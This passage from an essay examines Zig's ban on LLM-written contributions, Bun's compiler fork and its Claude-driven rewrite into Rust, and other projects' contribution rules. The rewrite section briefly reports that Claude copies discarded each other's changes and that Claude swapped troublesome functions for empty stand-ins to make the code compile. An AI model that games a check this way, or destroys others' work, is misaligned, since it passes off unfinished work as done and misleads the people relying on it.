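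Zig does not appear to have adopted such a filter. It had not announced one in its *News* by July 2026, and that month's code of conduct required a sponsor only for language proposals. In October the README still had instructions on what not to use for pull requests, which suggests that Zig was still accepting them from strangers.

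## Bun's faster compiler and its departure from Zig

Around the time of Cro's post, the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, announced a much faster version of the Zig compiler and said Zig's ban was the reason they weren't contributing it. By mid-May 2026 they had moved Bun to Rust. Zig would have refused the patch even without the ban, and Bun's developers had other reasons to leave.

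### A fork that compiled four times faster

Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, wrote his first line of Zig in April 2021 and had the initial version of Bun a year later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025. It was already a close partner and credited Bun with helping to scale the infrastructure of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Bun's developers work in a way that Zig forbids. Sumner said that they hadn't been typing code themselves "for many months now", and that this was more or less true even before the acquisition (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*).

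They also kept a fork of Zig, a separately maintained copy of the compiler. In late April 2026, they reported that two changes let this fork compile Bun four times faster. The first was to run semantic analysis on several processor cores, where the official compiler used one. In this stage, the compiler works out what each name refers to, what type each value has and whether the operations on it make sense. The second change was to the backend, which turns the analysed program into machine code. Bun's fork divided the program into several modules so that LLVM could process them at the same time.

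The team said it had no plans to contribute the work to the original project, because "Zig has a strict ban on LLM-authored contributions". Willison quoted this in his note of 30 April, and many people first heard of Cro's argument alongside it.

### Why Zig did not want the patch

Matthew Lugg, the core team member who posts as mlugg, answered on Ziggit in *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*. He called AI "entirely besides the point" and gave technical reasons for not wanting either change.

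Lugg did not object to the goal of parallel semantic analysis. The team had long planned it and had designed the compiler with it in mind, but the language had to change first. Under Zig's old rules, whether a program compiled could depend on the order in which the compiler analysed its types and declarations. In a simplified example, two types refer to each other, and the compiler succeeds if it starts with type A but reports an error if it starts with type B. A compiler running on one core always starts with the same type, so the result is always the same. On several cores, the order depends on which core reaches its type first, so the same program may compile on one run and fail on the next.

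In version 0.16.0, the team rewrote its type resolution rules to avoid this problem. Bun's fork did not include the new rules or solve the problem another way, so Lugg concluded that its results would vary between runs. He wrote that developers don't want a compiler that fails with a nonsense error 30% of the time. The 30% looks like a figure of speech, and he did not describe an actual failed build. But he knows the compiler well, and his explanation of the fault is specific enough that Bun's developers could have checked it.

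He was less worried about splitting LLVM's work, which he thought was fine in theory for debug builds (the quick, unoptimised builds programmers make while they work). But splitting the work can only save so much time, because LLVM still has to compile all the code, which it does slowly. Bun's build took 20 seconds with the change, and Lugg thought that was probably as fast as this approach could get. The core team considered 20 seconds "an entirely unacceptable amount of time to wait" for every rebuild.

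#### The timings

The team had instead worked on replacing LLVM for debug builds and on incremental compilation, which recompiles only what a programmer's edit affects. Lugg timed both on the Zig compiler's own source code:

| Build | Time | Speed compared with LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch with LLVM | about 2 minutes | 1× |
| From scratch with Zig's own x86_64 backend | 31 seconds | about 4× |
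| First build with incremental compilation on | 40 seconds | about 3× |
| Five rebuilds after small edits | 0.17 to 0.37 seconds | more than 300× |

So the fourfold gain was already available in the official compiler. Zig's own backend for x86_64, the processor type in most PCs, had been the default for debug builds since version 0.15. The Zig Software Foundation's *Release Notes* report a fivefold gain from this backend. Using it also reduced memory use in Lugg's test from about 4 GB to 1 GB.

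These options would not have suited every Bun developer immediately. Zig's backend for aarch64, the processor type in recent Macs, was not yet stable, so Lugg suggested that Mac users build an x86_64 program and run it through Apple's translation software. Bun would also have had to move its code to a newer Zig. One Ziggit member pointed out that the fork had added private fields, which the official language lacks, and wondered how its developers planned to move past version 0.15.

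Someone has since tried that move with Buz, an experimental fork of Bun's code from before the Rust rewrite. Buz currently requires contributors to use an LLM. It follows the latest Zig and rebuilds in under a second, but it runs only on x86_64 Linux, doesn't pass all of Bun's tests and has known security holes. It therefore shows that Lugg's advice could work for a program of Bun's size, but not that following it would have been easy.

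#### Optimised builds

A Ziggit member replied that a faster LLVM backend would still help with release builds, the optimised versions that users receive. He often waited two minutes for one to test a small improvement. Lugg answered that Bun's method was wrong for this purpose because LLVM optimises each module separately. Bun's fork assigned functions to modules by a hash of their names, which was effectively random, so two functions that LLVM should have optimised together could easily end up in different modules.

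Another member pointed out that LLVM can make limited optimisations across modules afterwards, and that Rust's compiler also splits programs. Lugg accepted both corrections, so splitting is less harmful than he had suggested. But Rust's compiler starts from the programmer's source modules, which tend to keep related functions together.

#### Willison's correction

Willison updated his note with a link to Lugg's reply, which he said gave reasons to refuse the patch "independent of the LLM issue". Anyone who read only Bun's statement would have thought the ban alone kept a fourfold speed-up from Zig's users.

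There doesn't appear to have been a pull request, either. Bun's developers said they did not plan to send one, and Lugg was explaining why the Zig team wouldn't have wanted one. Zig therefore never had to decide whether to reject good code because of how its authors made it.

### From Zig to Rust in eleven days

In early May people found a branch of Bun's repository in which Claude was translating the program into Rust. Jarred Sumner said on Hacker News that people were overreacting to code that didn't work, that the team hadn't committed to a rewrite, and that it would very probably throw out all the code, but he merged the branch on 14 May.

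Sumner (2026) published his full account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, on 8 July and gave memory bugs as the main reason for the rewrite. Bun has to manage both memory that JavaScript frees automatically and memory that Zig programmers must free explicitly. Its developers kept finding places where the program used memory after freeing it, freed it twice or never freed it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes and inserts most of the cleanup itself. Sumner did not blame Zig or mention its AI ban. He noted that other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs and wrote that Bun wouldn't have got so far without the language.

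Before the rewrite, the team had planned to stay with Zig and adopt stricter coding rules and pointer types that track what is using a piece of memory. Sumner disliked this because the code would be clumsier than Rust and still lack its guarantees. He then decided to spend a week testing whether an unreleased model, Claude Fable 5, could do the translation.

#### How the rewrite worked

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner chose a close translation over a redesign so that his colleagues would recognise the result and could tidy it up later. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and had Claude write up the answers as a guide. He also had it record how long each piece of data must stay in memory.

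He tried the process on three files, then ran it on all of them with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changes without the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. None of the translated code worked at first. Fixing the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves.

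Sumner had to intervene several times. Early on, the copies disrupted each other's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He mostly dealt with such problems by changing the instructions for the whole process rather than repairing the code by hand.

The final check was Bun's test suite. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that having the tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, was crucial because they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation, which added about a million lines, once every test passed on every platform.

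The tokens would have cost an outside customer about $165,000. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year for the rewrite. A commenter in the Ziggit discussion of Kelley's reply called the comparison misleading because a year of ordinary work would have produced code in normal Rust style, while Bun's team still has to clean up a literal translation. This is a fair criticism of the price comparison, though the translated program works. Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the rewrite and later work had removed. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release in Rust on 20 August.

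### Kelley's answer

Kelley (2026) replied a day after Sumner's post with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, which he later revised. He attributed the split to the "diverging value systems of the two projects" and the resulting breakdown in relations, and wrote that the features of the two languages had nothing to do with it. For example, Sumner had wanted him to put other work aside and build better support for code editors, while Kelley had longer-term plans for the language.

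Kelley objected mainly to the quality of Bun's code. Zig's team regularly reads its users' programs to see how the language affects them and what a planned change would break. In Bun, it found "hacks on top of hacks" and features added so quickly that nobody stopped to remove old faults. Kelley was also embarrassed that people took Bun as the example of Zig code. Critics already attacked Zig for not preventing memory errors, and Bun, its most famous program, was full of them.

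Bun had been giving the foundation $60,000 a year. The payments stopped without notice after Anthropic bought Bun, but Kelley had expected that and the foundation could afford it. He says the team was relieved by the acquisition, suspected within days that Bun would move to Rust, and hoped it would. He also says the acquisition brought Zig a surge of "drive by slop contributions" because people now associated the language with Claude, but he gives no figures. The surge may have lengthened Zig's pull request queue, but it can't be the original reason for the ban, which predates the acquisition.

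#### Where he disputes Sumner's account

Kelley argued that some of the gains Sumner credited to Rust were already available in Zig. Sumner attributed a speed increase of 2% to 5% to link-time optimisation, in which the compiler improves a program while joining its parts together. Zig had supported this for as long as Bun had existed, though Kelley's team had stopped enabling it by default because of bugs in LLVM. Much of the reduction in Bun's file size also came from separate engineering work. Commenters in the Ziggit thread on Sumner's post made similar complaints. These complaints apply less to his main reason for leaving Zig, because Zig does not stop a programmer from forgetting to free memory.

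He also asked why anyone should trust the test suite with a million new lines when it had missed so many bugs in the old ones. But in the rewrite, the tests were only meant to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version, which they can do even if both share an old bug. They can't detect a difference that nobody wrote a test for, as the 19 new bugs show.

Kelley also noticed that Sumner's long post did not say how fast the Rust version compiles. Kelley could build the Zig compiler, about 600,000 lines, from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuild it after an edit in 0.09 seconds. The purpose of Bun's fork in April was faster compilation. By July, Sumner was writing about memory bugs instead, so slow compilation was probably not why he left.

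### What the case tests

The contributor poker argument is about contributors the Zig core team doesn't know. The team had been reading the Bun developers' code for years and had a monthly meeting with them, so it didn't need to judge how they worked from their use of LLMs.

Kelley's post suggests that Zig's core team knew Bun's developers well and had little faith in their code, so even an exemption for trusted contributors might not have covered them. In *The Zig project's rationale for their anti-AI contribution policy*, gorgoiler assumed instead that the Bun team must by now have established itself as a meaningful contributor, and that the origin of its code therefore shouldn't matter.

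The patch is no better as a test, because merging it would probably have done Zig more harm than good. The core team would have had to answer reports of random failures and eventually replace the code with the version it had planned. Zig could have refused the patch on those grounds even if Bun's developers had written every line by hand.

Zig's ban would be harder to defend if the core team wanted the change. Suppose Bun had sent a small, well-tested speed-up that would take a maintainer 40 hours to write and five to review. Reviewing it would save 35 hours, or seven for each hour of review, compared with three for an ordinary newcomer. Zig's rule would still exclude the change if an LLM had written the code, but contributor poker gives little reason to exclude it when reviewers already know the authors.

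In the Ziggit thread, one member found it telling that Bun's developers hadn't vetted and edited their code until they could stand behind it as their own. Another replied that careful vetting would have made no difference, because they had used AI and Zig would not welcome the result. He was right about the rule, and a real drawback of it is that a team that knows Zig will refuse its work has no reason to make that work good enough to share.

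Bun's developers could still have shared what they had learned. A Ziggit member suggested that they separate the changes, work out why each one made the compiler faster, and file a ticket for each. The core team could have used a good explanation even if it didn't want the code. But the ban also covers issues, so Bun's developers would have had to write the tickets without the AI tool they use for nearly everything.

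The Rust rewrite instead bears on whether LLM-written code can be any good, and it is evidence against Kelley's "invariably garbage". Kelley admitted that he hadn't thought the technology was up to the job, but said of Sumner that "he did it". The rewrite doesn't count against Cro's argument, because Sumner didn't ask any of Zig's reviewers to read his million lines.

Sumner's method would not have saved the compiler patch either. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, listed what a project needs to repeat the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. Sumner also had a working program to copy, so whenever Claude was unsure what the Rust version should do, it could find the answer in the Zig version. Zig's team had no such program to copy for parallel analysis. It first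 had to decide what the language's rules should be, which tests can't determine.

### Did the ban drive Bun away?

The timing makes the ban look like a reason for Bun's departure from Zig. Bun's team complained about the ban in late April, and Sumner began the translation about a week later. Anderson noted that Zig's policy conflicted with how the team works. Maintaining a fork is also a burden, because its owner has to merge every new version of the official compiler or fall behind. If Bun could never contribute its changes back, it would have to keep doing this for as long as it used Zig.

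Even without the ban, Lugg would have refused the patch for the same reasons, and Bun would still have had its fork and its memory bugs. The relationship had also broken down before April. Kelley says Bun's developers stopped attending the monthly meetings after the acquisition, without cancelling them.

By May, a rewrite had become practical. Sumner wrote that until very recently a project like Bun could not change languages, and that without AI the team would have kept fixing the same kinds of bugs one at a time. An unreleased model could now do the work in days, which gave him a solution to a problem that had troubled him for years.

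Sumner may have left out the ban because he works for Anthropic, and a public quarrel over AI policy would have distracted from a post advertising the company's new model. Kelley would hardly want to say that his own rule drove away a major user. But both give reasons for Bun's departure that would hold without the ban. Frank Denis, one of Cro's two examples of a successful bet, also suggested in *Bun's problem may be developing in the open* that the root of Bun's trouble might be its original technical decisions and not anything inherent to Zig. The ban probably just added friction to a relationship that was already ending.

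### What Zig lost

Zig arguably lost a demanding test of its compiler when Bun left. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and few other programs are likely to have tested the compiler as hard. Any compiler bugs that Bun's developers find now will be in Rust's compiler. Zig also lost Bun's $60,000 a year, which would have paid for 1,000 hours of contractors' time, about a fifth of what the foundation bought in 2024. An earlier version of Kelley's post thanked Bun for this money and said it had gone to contributors working on Zig.

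Bun's fork may also have contained features that Zig's users would have liked. Sumner mentions that his team added support for AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects many memory errors while a program runs. It is unclear whether an LLM wrote that code or whether Zig's core team would have wanted it. But if the code was good, it shows better than the famous patch what a project can miss when a capable user stops trying to contribute.

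The case that Zig lost little is stronger, at least as far as the ban is concerned. Its users could already get the fourfold speed-up and rebuilds hundreds of times faster from the official compiler, without random failures. The donations ended months before the argument about the patch, and Hashimoto's latest pledge is worth more than three times as much a year. Kelley no longer has to answer for code he disliked. One Hacker News reader had predicted that someone would improve Bun's fork into a better and faster Zig outside the official project, but Bun's own developers gave up on the fork within weeks.

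## Four other projects' rules for the same shortage of reviewers

Zig's core team already knew the people who wrote Bun's patch, so other projects' rules for strangers are a better test of contributor poker. Many projects are short of reviewers and receive LLM-based PRs, but few have banned them as Zig did. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Open Source Says No was tracking 221 projects on 20 November 2026. Twenty-four of them banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

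Four projects have explained their rules in enough detail to compare with Cro's post. Like Zig, the game engine Godot and the compiler project LLVM want to train newcomers through review, but they allow some AI use. The web browser Ladybird has stopped taking code from outsiders. Ghostty, Mitchell Hashimoto's terminal, lets newcomers use AI but makes them introduce themselves first.

### Godot's near-ban

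Godot has so many open PRs that the number has become a running joke among its users. In Godot Engine's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (30 June 2026), the Godot Foundation attributed much of the backlog to a shortage of qualified reviewers. The Foundation wrote that it had "successfully ignored" the shortage until AI made PRs easier to produce without giving anyone more time to review them. Cro gives the same account of Zig, which was also short of reviewers before AI-generated PRs arrived.

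The foundation's reason for restricting AI is close to Cro's too. It wants new contributors to become maintainers, and it wants reviewers to spend their time on people who can learn. It also argues that AI contributions hurt reviewers' morale, which Cro's post doesn't discuss. Volunteers put up with tedious reviewing because they feel they are teaching someone who may one day join them, and they have less reason to do it if their feedback goes to a machine. Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, had already called AI slop PRs "increasingly draining and demoralizing" in February, as PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* reported.

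A bad PR can lose a project much more time than it takes to read, because it can discourage the reviewer. If a bad PR puts off a volunteer who reviews for five hours a week, and the volunteer stays away for a month, the project loses about 20 hours of reviewing.

The foundation's argument that LLMs can't learn from specific feedback is weaker. It is a good reason to refuse PRs from autonomous agents and from people who relay a chatbot's replies, but not from newcomers who read the feedback themselves.

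#### From the announcement to the final wording

The June announcement described rules that the foundation had not yet written. Contributors would have to write all the code themselves, use AI only for menial jobs such as completing a line or finding and replacing text, and disclose any AI help with code. They could not use AI to write to other people, though they could use machine translation for their own words. Godot was already banning accounts automatically for using autonomous agents or for vibe coding.

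A July copy of Godot Engine's *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI use but prohibited only contributions made entirely by AI. A stricter version was in place by December, according to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026). This version forbids AI-written discussion, pull requests from agents, AI-generated media and "substantial" AI-generated code. Changes of up to 15 lines count as trivial. Contributors may use code completion if it produces what they would have typed anyway, and must disclose any part of their work that they didn't fully write.

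The final text also lets maintainers decline to review AI-assisted PRs. For small patches, this is close to the priority rule that contributor poker supports, because reviewers can accept a useful fix they notice but don't have to look for one. Zig's ban doesn't let reviewers accept such fixes.

#### Permission for large changes

Godot's other new rule, which isn't about AI, requires anyone with three or fewer merged PRs to get explicit permission from the maintainers before contributing a new feature or a significant restructuring of the code. The foundation wants newcomers to learn the codebase and build trust through bug fixes and documentation first.

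In the earlier model, reviewing a 10,000-line PR from a stranger with a 10% chance of becoming trusted lost Zig 30 hours. Suppose the same person first gets four small fixes merged, and the reviewers now put the chance at 40%. The 50-hour review then gains Zig 0.40 × 200 − 50 = 30 hours. The reviewers know more about the author, though the code may be no better. Asking permission first also lets a maintainer turn down an unwanted feature before anyone spends weeks writing it.

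A reviewer can check this rule by counting, without guessing how anyone wrote their code. In June 2026, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) introduced a similarly mechanical control that lets projects cap how many PRs such users can have open at once, with exceptions for people the maintainers trust.

Godot's count of a newcomer's earlier PRs is easy to game. Four corrected typos count as much as four difficult bug fixes, and an LLM can find four typos in a minute, so the maintainers still have to look at what those PRs contained.

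#### What Godot gave up

Godot merged about 3,700 PRs over two release cycles before its new policy, and 47 of them (1.27%) came with a disclosure of AI use. Zig has never published a comparable figure. Santra (2026), in *Godot draws clear line on AI assisted contributions*, took the figures from Verschelde, who said that some of the 47 were his own experiments. If the figures are representative, Godot loses very little by refusing most AI-generated code.

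The figure leaves out undisclosed AI use and every PR that Godot rejected. It would support the claim that LLM-based PRs are worse than others only if such PRs made up clearly more than 1.27% of those Godot received. Verschelde's complaints about their volume suggest they did, but he didn't count them.

It is too early to tell whether the stricter rules have shortened Godot's queue. Russell Kay, who heads the game engine GameMaker, announced on 1 December that his company was adopting the same rules for outside contributions, partly to keep the maintenance work manageable.

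### LLVM and the beginner's issue

The maintainers of LLVM, the set of compiler components that Zig uses for release builds, give a reason for helping newcomers similar to Zig's contributor poker, but their rule is much more permissive. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* explains that before LLMs, maintainers would often review any change at all, simply because sending one showed interest from a potential long-term contributor. During 2025 they saw more of what LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* calls "nuisance contributions" made with LLMs, and they decided they needed a formal policy.

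LLVM's contributors can use any tools they like, but they must review everything an LLM produces before asking anyone else to. They are responsible for the result, must be able to answer questions about it, and must label work that contains substantial generated material. Agents may not post anything without a person's approval. These rules also cover design proposals and security reports, so someone who uses an LLM to find a security flaw can check it and report it openly, which Zig's code of conduct doesn't allow.

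#### A contribution worth its review

Under LLVM's "golden rule", a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort reviewers put into checking it. LLVM's maintainers took the idea from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, which calls a contribution "extractive" when it takes more from a project's producers than it gives them.

If the golden rule counted only the code, it would rule out many of the newcomers Cro wants to help, such as the person who wrote the fix for empty text. But LLVM's maintainers also encourage one another to spend time on new contributors, because training them sustains the project. So the value of a contribution must include what its author may do later, which makes the golden rule the same calculation as contributor poker. Zig makes that calculation once for all LLM users, while LLVM leaves its reviewers to make it for each PR.

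An AI-assisted PR can pass if it is unusually valuable or easy to check. LLVM's policy gives the example of a PR with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves what a program does. The proof saves reviewers from working out by hand whether the optimisation is correct. They still have to decide whether LLVM needs it, but they can find good LLM-based patches much faster when those patches come with evidence like this.

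LLVM is also gentler with people who break its policy. A maintainer who thinks a PR breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking the author to justify the review time, and suggests making the change smaller or more useful. The maintainer can also label the PR "extractive" so that other reviewers give it lower priority. If the author doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the discussion. This is fairer to people who are wrongly suspected, since they can respond by explaining their code, but it takes more of the reviewers' time than Zig's approach of closing the PR and banning the author.

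#### Where LLVM does ban AI

LLVM makes an exception to this tolerance for issues labelled "good first issue", which its contributors pick out to help newcomers get to know the code. Nobody may use AI to fix them. The ban dates from December 2025, when LLVM's *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (2025) said that using AI on them "makes no sense". LLVM's documentation for version 23.1.0, published in August 2026, still included the ban.

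LLVM bases this rule on the learning claim, but only for tasks whose main purpose is learning. These issues are usually not urgent, so a quick fix is worth little to LLVM. If an LLM writes the fix, the newcomer misses the exercise, and nobody else can learn from fixing that issue. The rule therefore applies to experienced contributors too. LLVM can justify it without claiming that LLM users make bad contributors in general.

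Godot's 15-line threshold works almost the other way round. It seems to let newcomers use AI, with disclosure, for the small fixes that people start with, and forbids it for the larger work that comes later. That makes sense for saving reviewers' time, since 15 lines are quick to check no matter who wrote them, but LLVM's rule is better for training people.

Zig could easily copy this rule, because Kelley's contributor guide already had tasks labeled "Contributor Friendly". Banning AI for those tasks alone would protect the training he cares about, but it wouldn't address the other LLM-based PRs in Zig's queue. LLVM is in a better position to deal with such PRs. Its maintainers credit part of its growth to "liberally granting commit access", which means letting many people change the code directly. Kelley prefers to keep Zig's core team small, which is partly why Zig's rule is stricter.

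The first draft of LLVM's policy, by the maintainer Reid Kleckner, limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*. The adopted policy only advises them to start with small contributions that they fully understand. A line limit would have been easier to enforce, but newcomers can still submit short patches they don't understand.

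There is little evidence so far of how well LLVM's policy works. The maintainers have kept the beginner rule and approved one exception to the human-in-the-loop requirement, for a bot that uses LLMs to maintain some of the build files. We can't tell from either fact whether reviewers lose less time than before, or how many people who start with a beginner issue become regular contributors.

### Ladybird and the patch that proves less

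Godot and LLVM still find future maintainers by looking at newcomers' PRs. Andreas Kling, the founder of Ladybird, has lost faith in that method. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) wrote that for decades open-source projects learned whom to trust through the code people sent. He saw a substantial patch as a reasonable sign of good faith because it took substantial effort. He no longer does, now that AI tools can produce such patches with little effort. Ladybird's own maintainers use these tools every day.

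Cro thinks people who use LLMs are worse bets than people who don't. If Kling is right, all newcomers have become harder to bet on, including those who have never used an LLM, because a reviewer can't tell from a patch whether its author wrote it by hand.

Suppose 100 newcomers want to contribute to a project. Twenty are committed, each with a 40% chance of becoming trusted, and eighty are casual, each with a 2% chance. Without LLMs, fifteen of the committed people and five of the casual ones write a substantial, well-tested patch. These twenty people have an average 30.5% chance of becoming trusted, so a five-hour review of one of their patches returns an average of 0.305 × 200 − 5 = 56 hours.

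Now LLMs let forty more of the casual newcomers send patches that look just as good. The reviewer has sixty patches, still only fifteen of them from committed people, so the average chance drops to 11.5% and a review returns 18 hours. Reviewing a patch from one of those fifteen would still return 75 hours if the reviewer knew who they were. But a newcomer who spent three weeks writing a patch by hand now waits in the same queue as someone who spent ten minutes prompting.

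This is a decent argument for Zig's ban. If the ban deterred or caught thirty of the extra forty, the average chance would recover to 21% and the return would recover to 37 hours. That would benefit honest newcomers who work by hand.

Cro also relies less on the first patch than Kling does, because he cares more about how contributors answer questions and whether they come back to fix their mistakes. LLMs can help people fake some of that, but faking it for a year is much harder than producing one impressive patch.

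#### Closing the door

Since 5 June 2026, Kling has allowed only maintainers to send PRs to Ladybird. The project closed all open outside PRs, and Kling ruled out accepting patches through issues, comments, email or forks. Outsiders can still report bugs and security flaws, test websites, and discuss design and web standards. Kling considers it "beside the point" whether somebody typed the code by hand. He wants changes to come from the people who will be responsible for them.

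He was also preparing to release a browser to the public and was worried about attackers. A browser runs whatever code a website sends it, so one well-disguised vulnerability can be enough for an attack. The model of contributor poker includes the time a bad newcomer wastes but not the harm a malicious one can do. We can account for that harm by subtracting qH from the net return, where q is the chance that a newcomer is an attacker who gets harmful code past review and H is the damage in hours of work, the unit used in the rest of the model.

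Even a tiny q can matter. If one newcomer in 10,000 is a successful attacker, and repairing the damage takes 200,000 hours (about a hundred people working for a year), qH is 20 hours. The return from an ordinary newcomer then falls from +15 hours to −5. Both numbers are invented, but the example shows how a browser project could accept Cro's premises and still turn newcomers away. It is a problem for Zig too, because a compromised compiler could plant a backdoor in every program it builds.

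Closing the project to outsiders doesn't remove this risk. Chiang argues that such limits address the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust. The malicious releases in the XZ attack and those of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, came from accounts that people already trusted. Ladybird has made it harder for a stranger to earn trust by sending patches, but it still has to protect its maintainers' accounts and choose new maintainers.

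#### What it costs to stop looking

Cro understandably thinks closing Zig to newcomers would be a bad sign, since the project has recruited its whole core team from its contributors. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's maintainers also started by sending patches to projects they cared about. A good bug report can show that someone is careful and persistent, but not that they are able to maintain part of a browser.

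The loss will take years to appear, and for now Ladybird is doing well. In its October newsletter, Ladybird (2026) reported that the maintainers had built a compiler for frequently used JavaScript code, replaced the browser's WebAssembly engine and moved page layout to its own thread, so that animations continue while a script is busy. The browser also passed 75,650 more checks than a month earlier in the Web Platform Tests, a suite that browser makers share. The first alpha came out on 23 November. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird’s first alpha release*, called it very impressive and found that most of the websites he tried worked correctly.

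Most of October's gain in the tests came in five days, after the maintainers told AI coding agents to fill in missing functionality. The agents made lots of small fixes, probably the sort that newcomers would once have started with and that LLVM now reserves for people who want to learn. Ladybird's maintainers evidently don't need strangers for this work any more, but they may need them in five years, when some of the current maintainers have moved on.

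### Ghostty asks before it reads

Hashimoto noticed the same change as Kling. On the project page of *Vouch*, published under his username mitchellh, he wrote that for more than twenty years, the effort of understanding a codebase and preparing a change was enough to filter out many poor contributions. Now that AI has removed that filter, he wants trusted people to vouch for newcomers explicitly, and he built Vouch to keep track of who has been vouched for.

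The contributing guide for Ghostty describes how this works for a newcomer:

1. They open a discussion and explain briefly what they want to change and why. They must write this in their own voice, without AI.
2. If a maintainer approves, the maintainer replies with "!vouch", and the newcomer can send PRs from then on.
3. If someone sends a PR without a vouch, the software closes it automatically.
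4. If someone repeatedly breaks the rules or sends poor work, the maintainers can "denounce" them. Their name goes on a public list, and bots close anything else they send.

Vouch stores the names in a plain text file, with a minus sign before the name of anyone denounced. Each project decides who can vouch and what a vouch permits. A project can also read other projects' lists, so a person Ghostty trusts is automatically welcome in any project that reads Ghostty's list.

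Once admitted, contributors may use AI to write code, provided they can explain without its help what the code does and how it interacts with the rest of Ghostty. The guide recommends that they question an agent about the codebase until they understand every effect of their change. Cro calls LLMs tools for offloading thought, whereas Hashimoto evidently believes a newcomer can learn from one. Ghostty's *AI Policy* exempts the maintainers from its rules on the grounds that they have shown they can be trusted to use good judgement. This is much like the exemption for trusted contributors that a Ziggit member suggested to Cro.

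#### Cro's reply on invitations

Cro doubted that invitations would change the case against LLM-based PRs. Invitations would shorten Zig's queue, but reviewers would still have to choose, and LLM users would be no better bets than before.

That follows only if LLM use still predicts something about people after a maintainer has vouched for them. In the earlier example of 100 newcomers, the forty LLM users had a 2% chance each. That 2% could be the average of four careful people with an 11% chance and thirty-six others with a 1% chance. If a maintainer can pick out the four from their requests, each has a slightly better chance than the ordinary newcomer's 10%, and reviewing them last would be a mistake. Cro is right if the requests all look alike.

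It is unclear how much a maintainer can learn from a short request. The request may show that a newcomer has run into a real problem and thought about how to solve it. But people can reword a request that a chatbot wrote, as Kelley says Zig contributors have done with their comments. And a maintainer can't test whether someone understands their code until the code exists.

The clearest advantage of Ghostty's system is that the conversation with a newcomer comes before the code review. Zig's reviewers found out who was relaying a chatbot's answers only after reading the code. A vouch request takes perhaps five minutes to read, so a maintainer could read all 100 in about eight hours, less time than two full reviews take. Even a modest improvement in the choice of newcomers would justify those hours.

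Strangers can also ask for a vouch directly. A student with no contacts needs only a clear paragraph and a maintainer willing to read it, whereas an invite tree would require knowing a member. That would help keep a project open to newcomers, as Cro wants.

Sharing the lists is riskier because it spreads mistakes. If Ghostty denounces someone unfairly, projects that person has never contacted may close their PRs. An attacker could also win over the least careful maintainer in a group of projects and then be welcome in all of them.

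Hashimoto labels Vouch experimental, and the project's page has no figures on how many people ask for a vouch or how they turn out. Vouch works with any code-hosting site, but its ready-made automation is for GitHub. Ghostty may have to rebuild part of the system, since Hashimoto announced in April that the project would leave GitHub (*Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, 2026).

### The same shortage, different rules

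Cro's premises about scarce reviewers and promising newcomers can lead to rules other than a ban. Godot and LLVM accept nearly all of those premises and still allow some use of AI, and Ghostty tries to learn about contributors before reviewing their code. None of the four projects has published figures from before and after its change, so Zig's rule may still be the most effective for a project with a small team and a long queue. Zig's reviewers don't have to judge how well a contributor used an LLM, but they do have to judge whether the contributor used one at all. Only Ladybird avoids both judgments, by no longer training newcomers through code review.

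| Project | Who may send code | AI use allowed | Does review still train newcomers? | What reviewers must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zig | Anyone | None in contributions | Yes | Whether the author used an LLM, and whether the code is good |
| Godot | Anyone, but large changes need permission until the author has four merged PRs | Code completion and trivial pieces of code, with disclosure; machine translation | Yes | Whether AI wrote a substantial part, and whether the author understands the code |
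| LLVM | Anyone | Any tool, if a person checks the result and answers for it; none on beginner issues | Yes, and some tasks exist for that purpose | Whether the contribution is worth the time it takes to review |
| Ladybird | Maintainers only | Maintainers use AI daily | No | Only other maintainers' code, plus outsiders' reports and ideas |
| Ghostty | Anyone a maintainer has vouched for | Code that the author can explain without AI; none in vouch requests | Yes, after the vouch | Whether the newcomer seems promising, then whether they understand their code |

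## What studies show about AI use and becoming a trusted contributor

None of these projects has given figures showing what its rule achieved, but researchers have tested parts of Cro's argument elsewhere. Their data come mostly from GitHub, which Zig left in November 2025, and nobody seems to have studied Zig's own newcomers. The studies can therefore show only how plausible his premises are for open source in general. They support some of the premises fairly well, but there is almost no evidence on the one his argument depends on most, that newcomers who use LLMs are less likely to become trusted contributors.

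### How much the people who stay contribute

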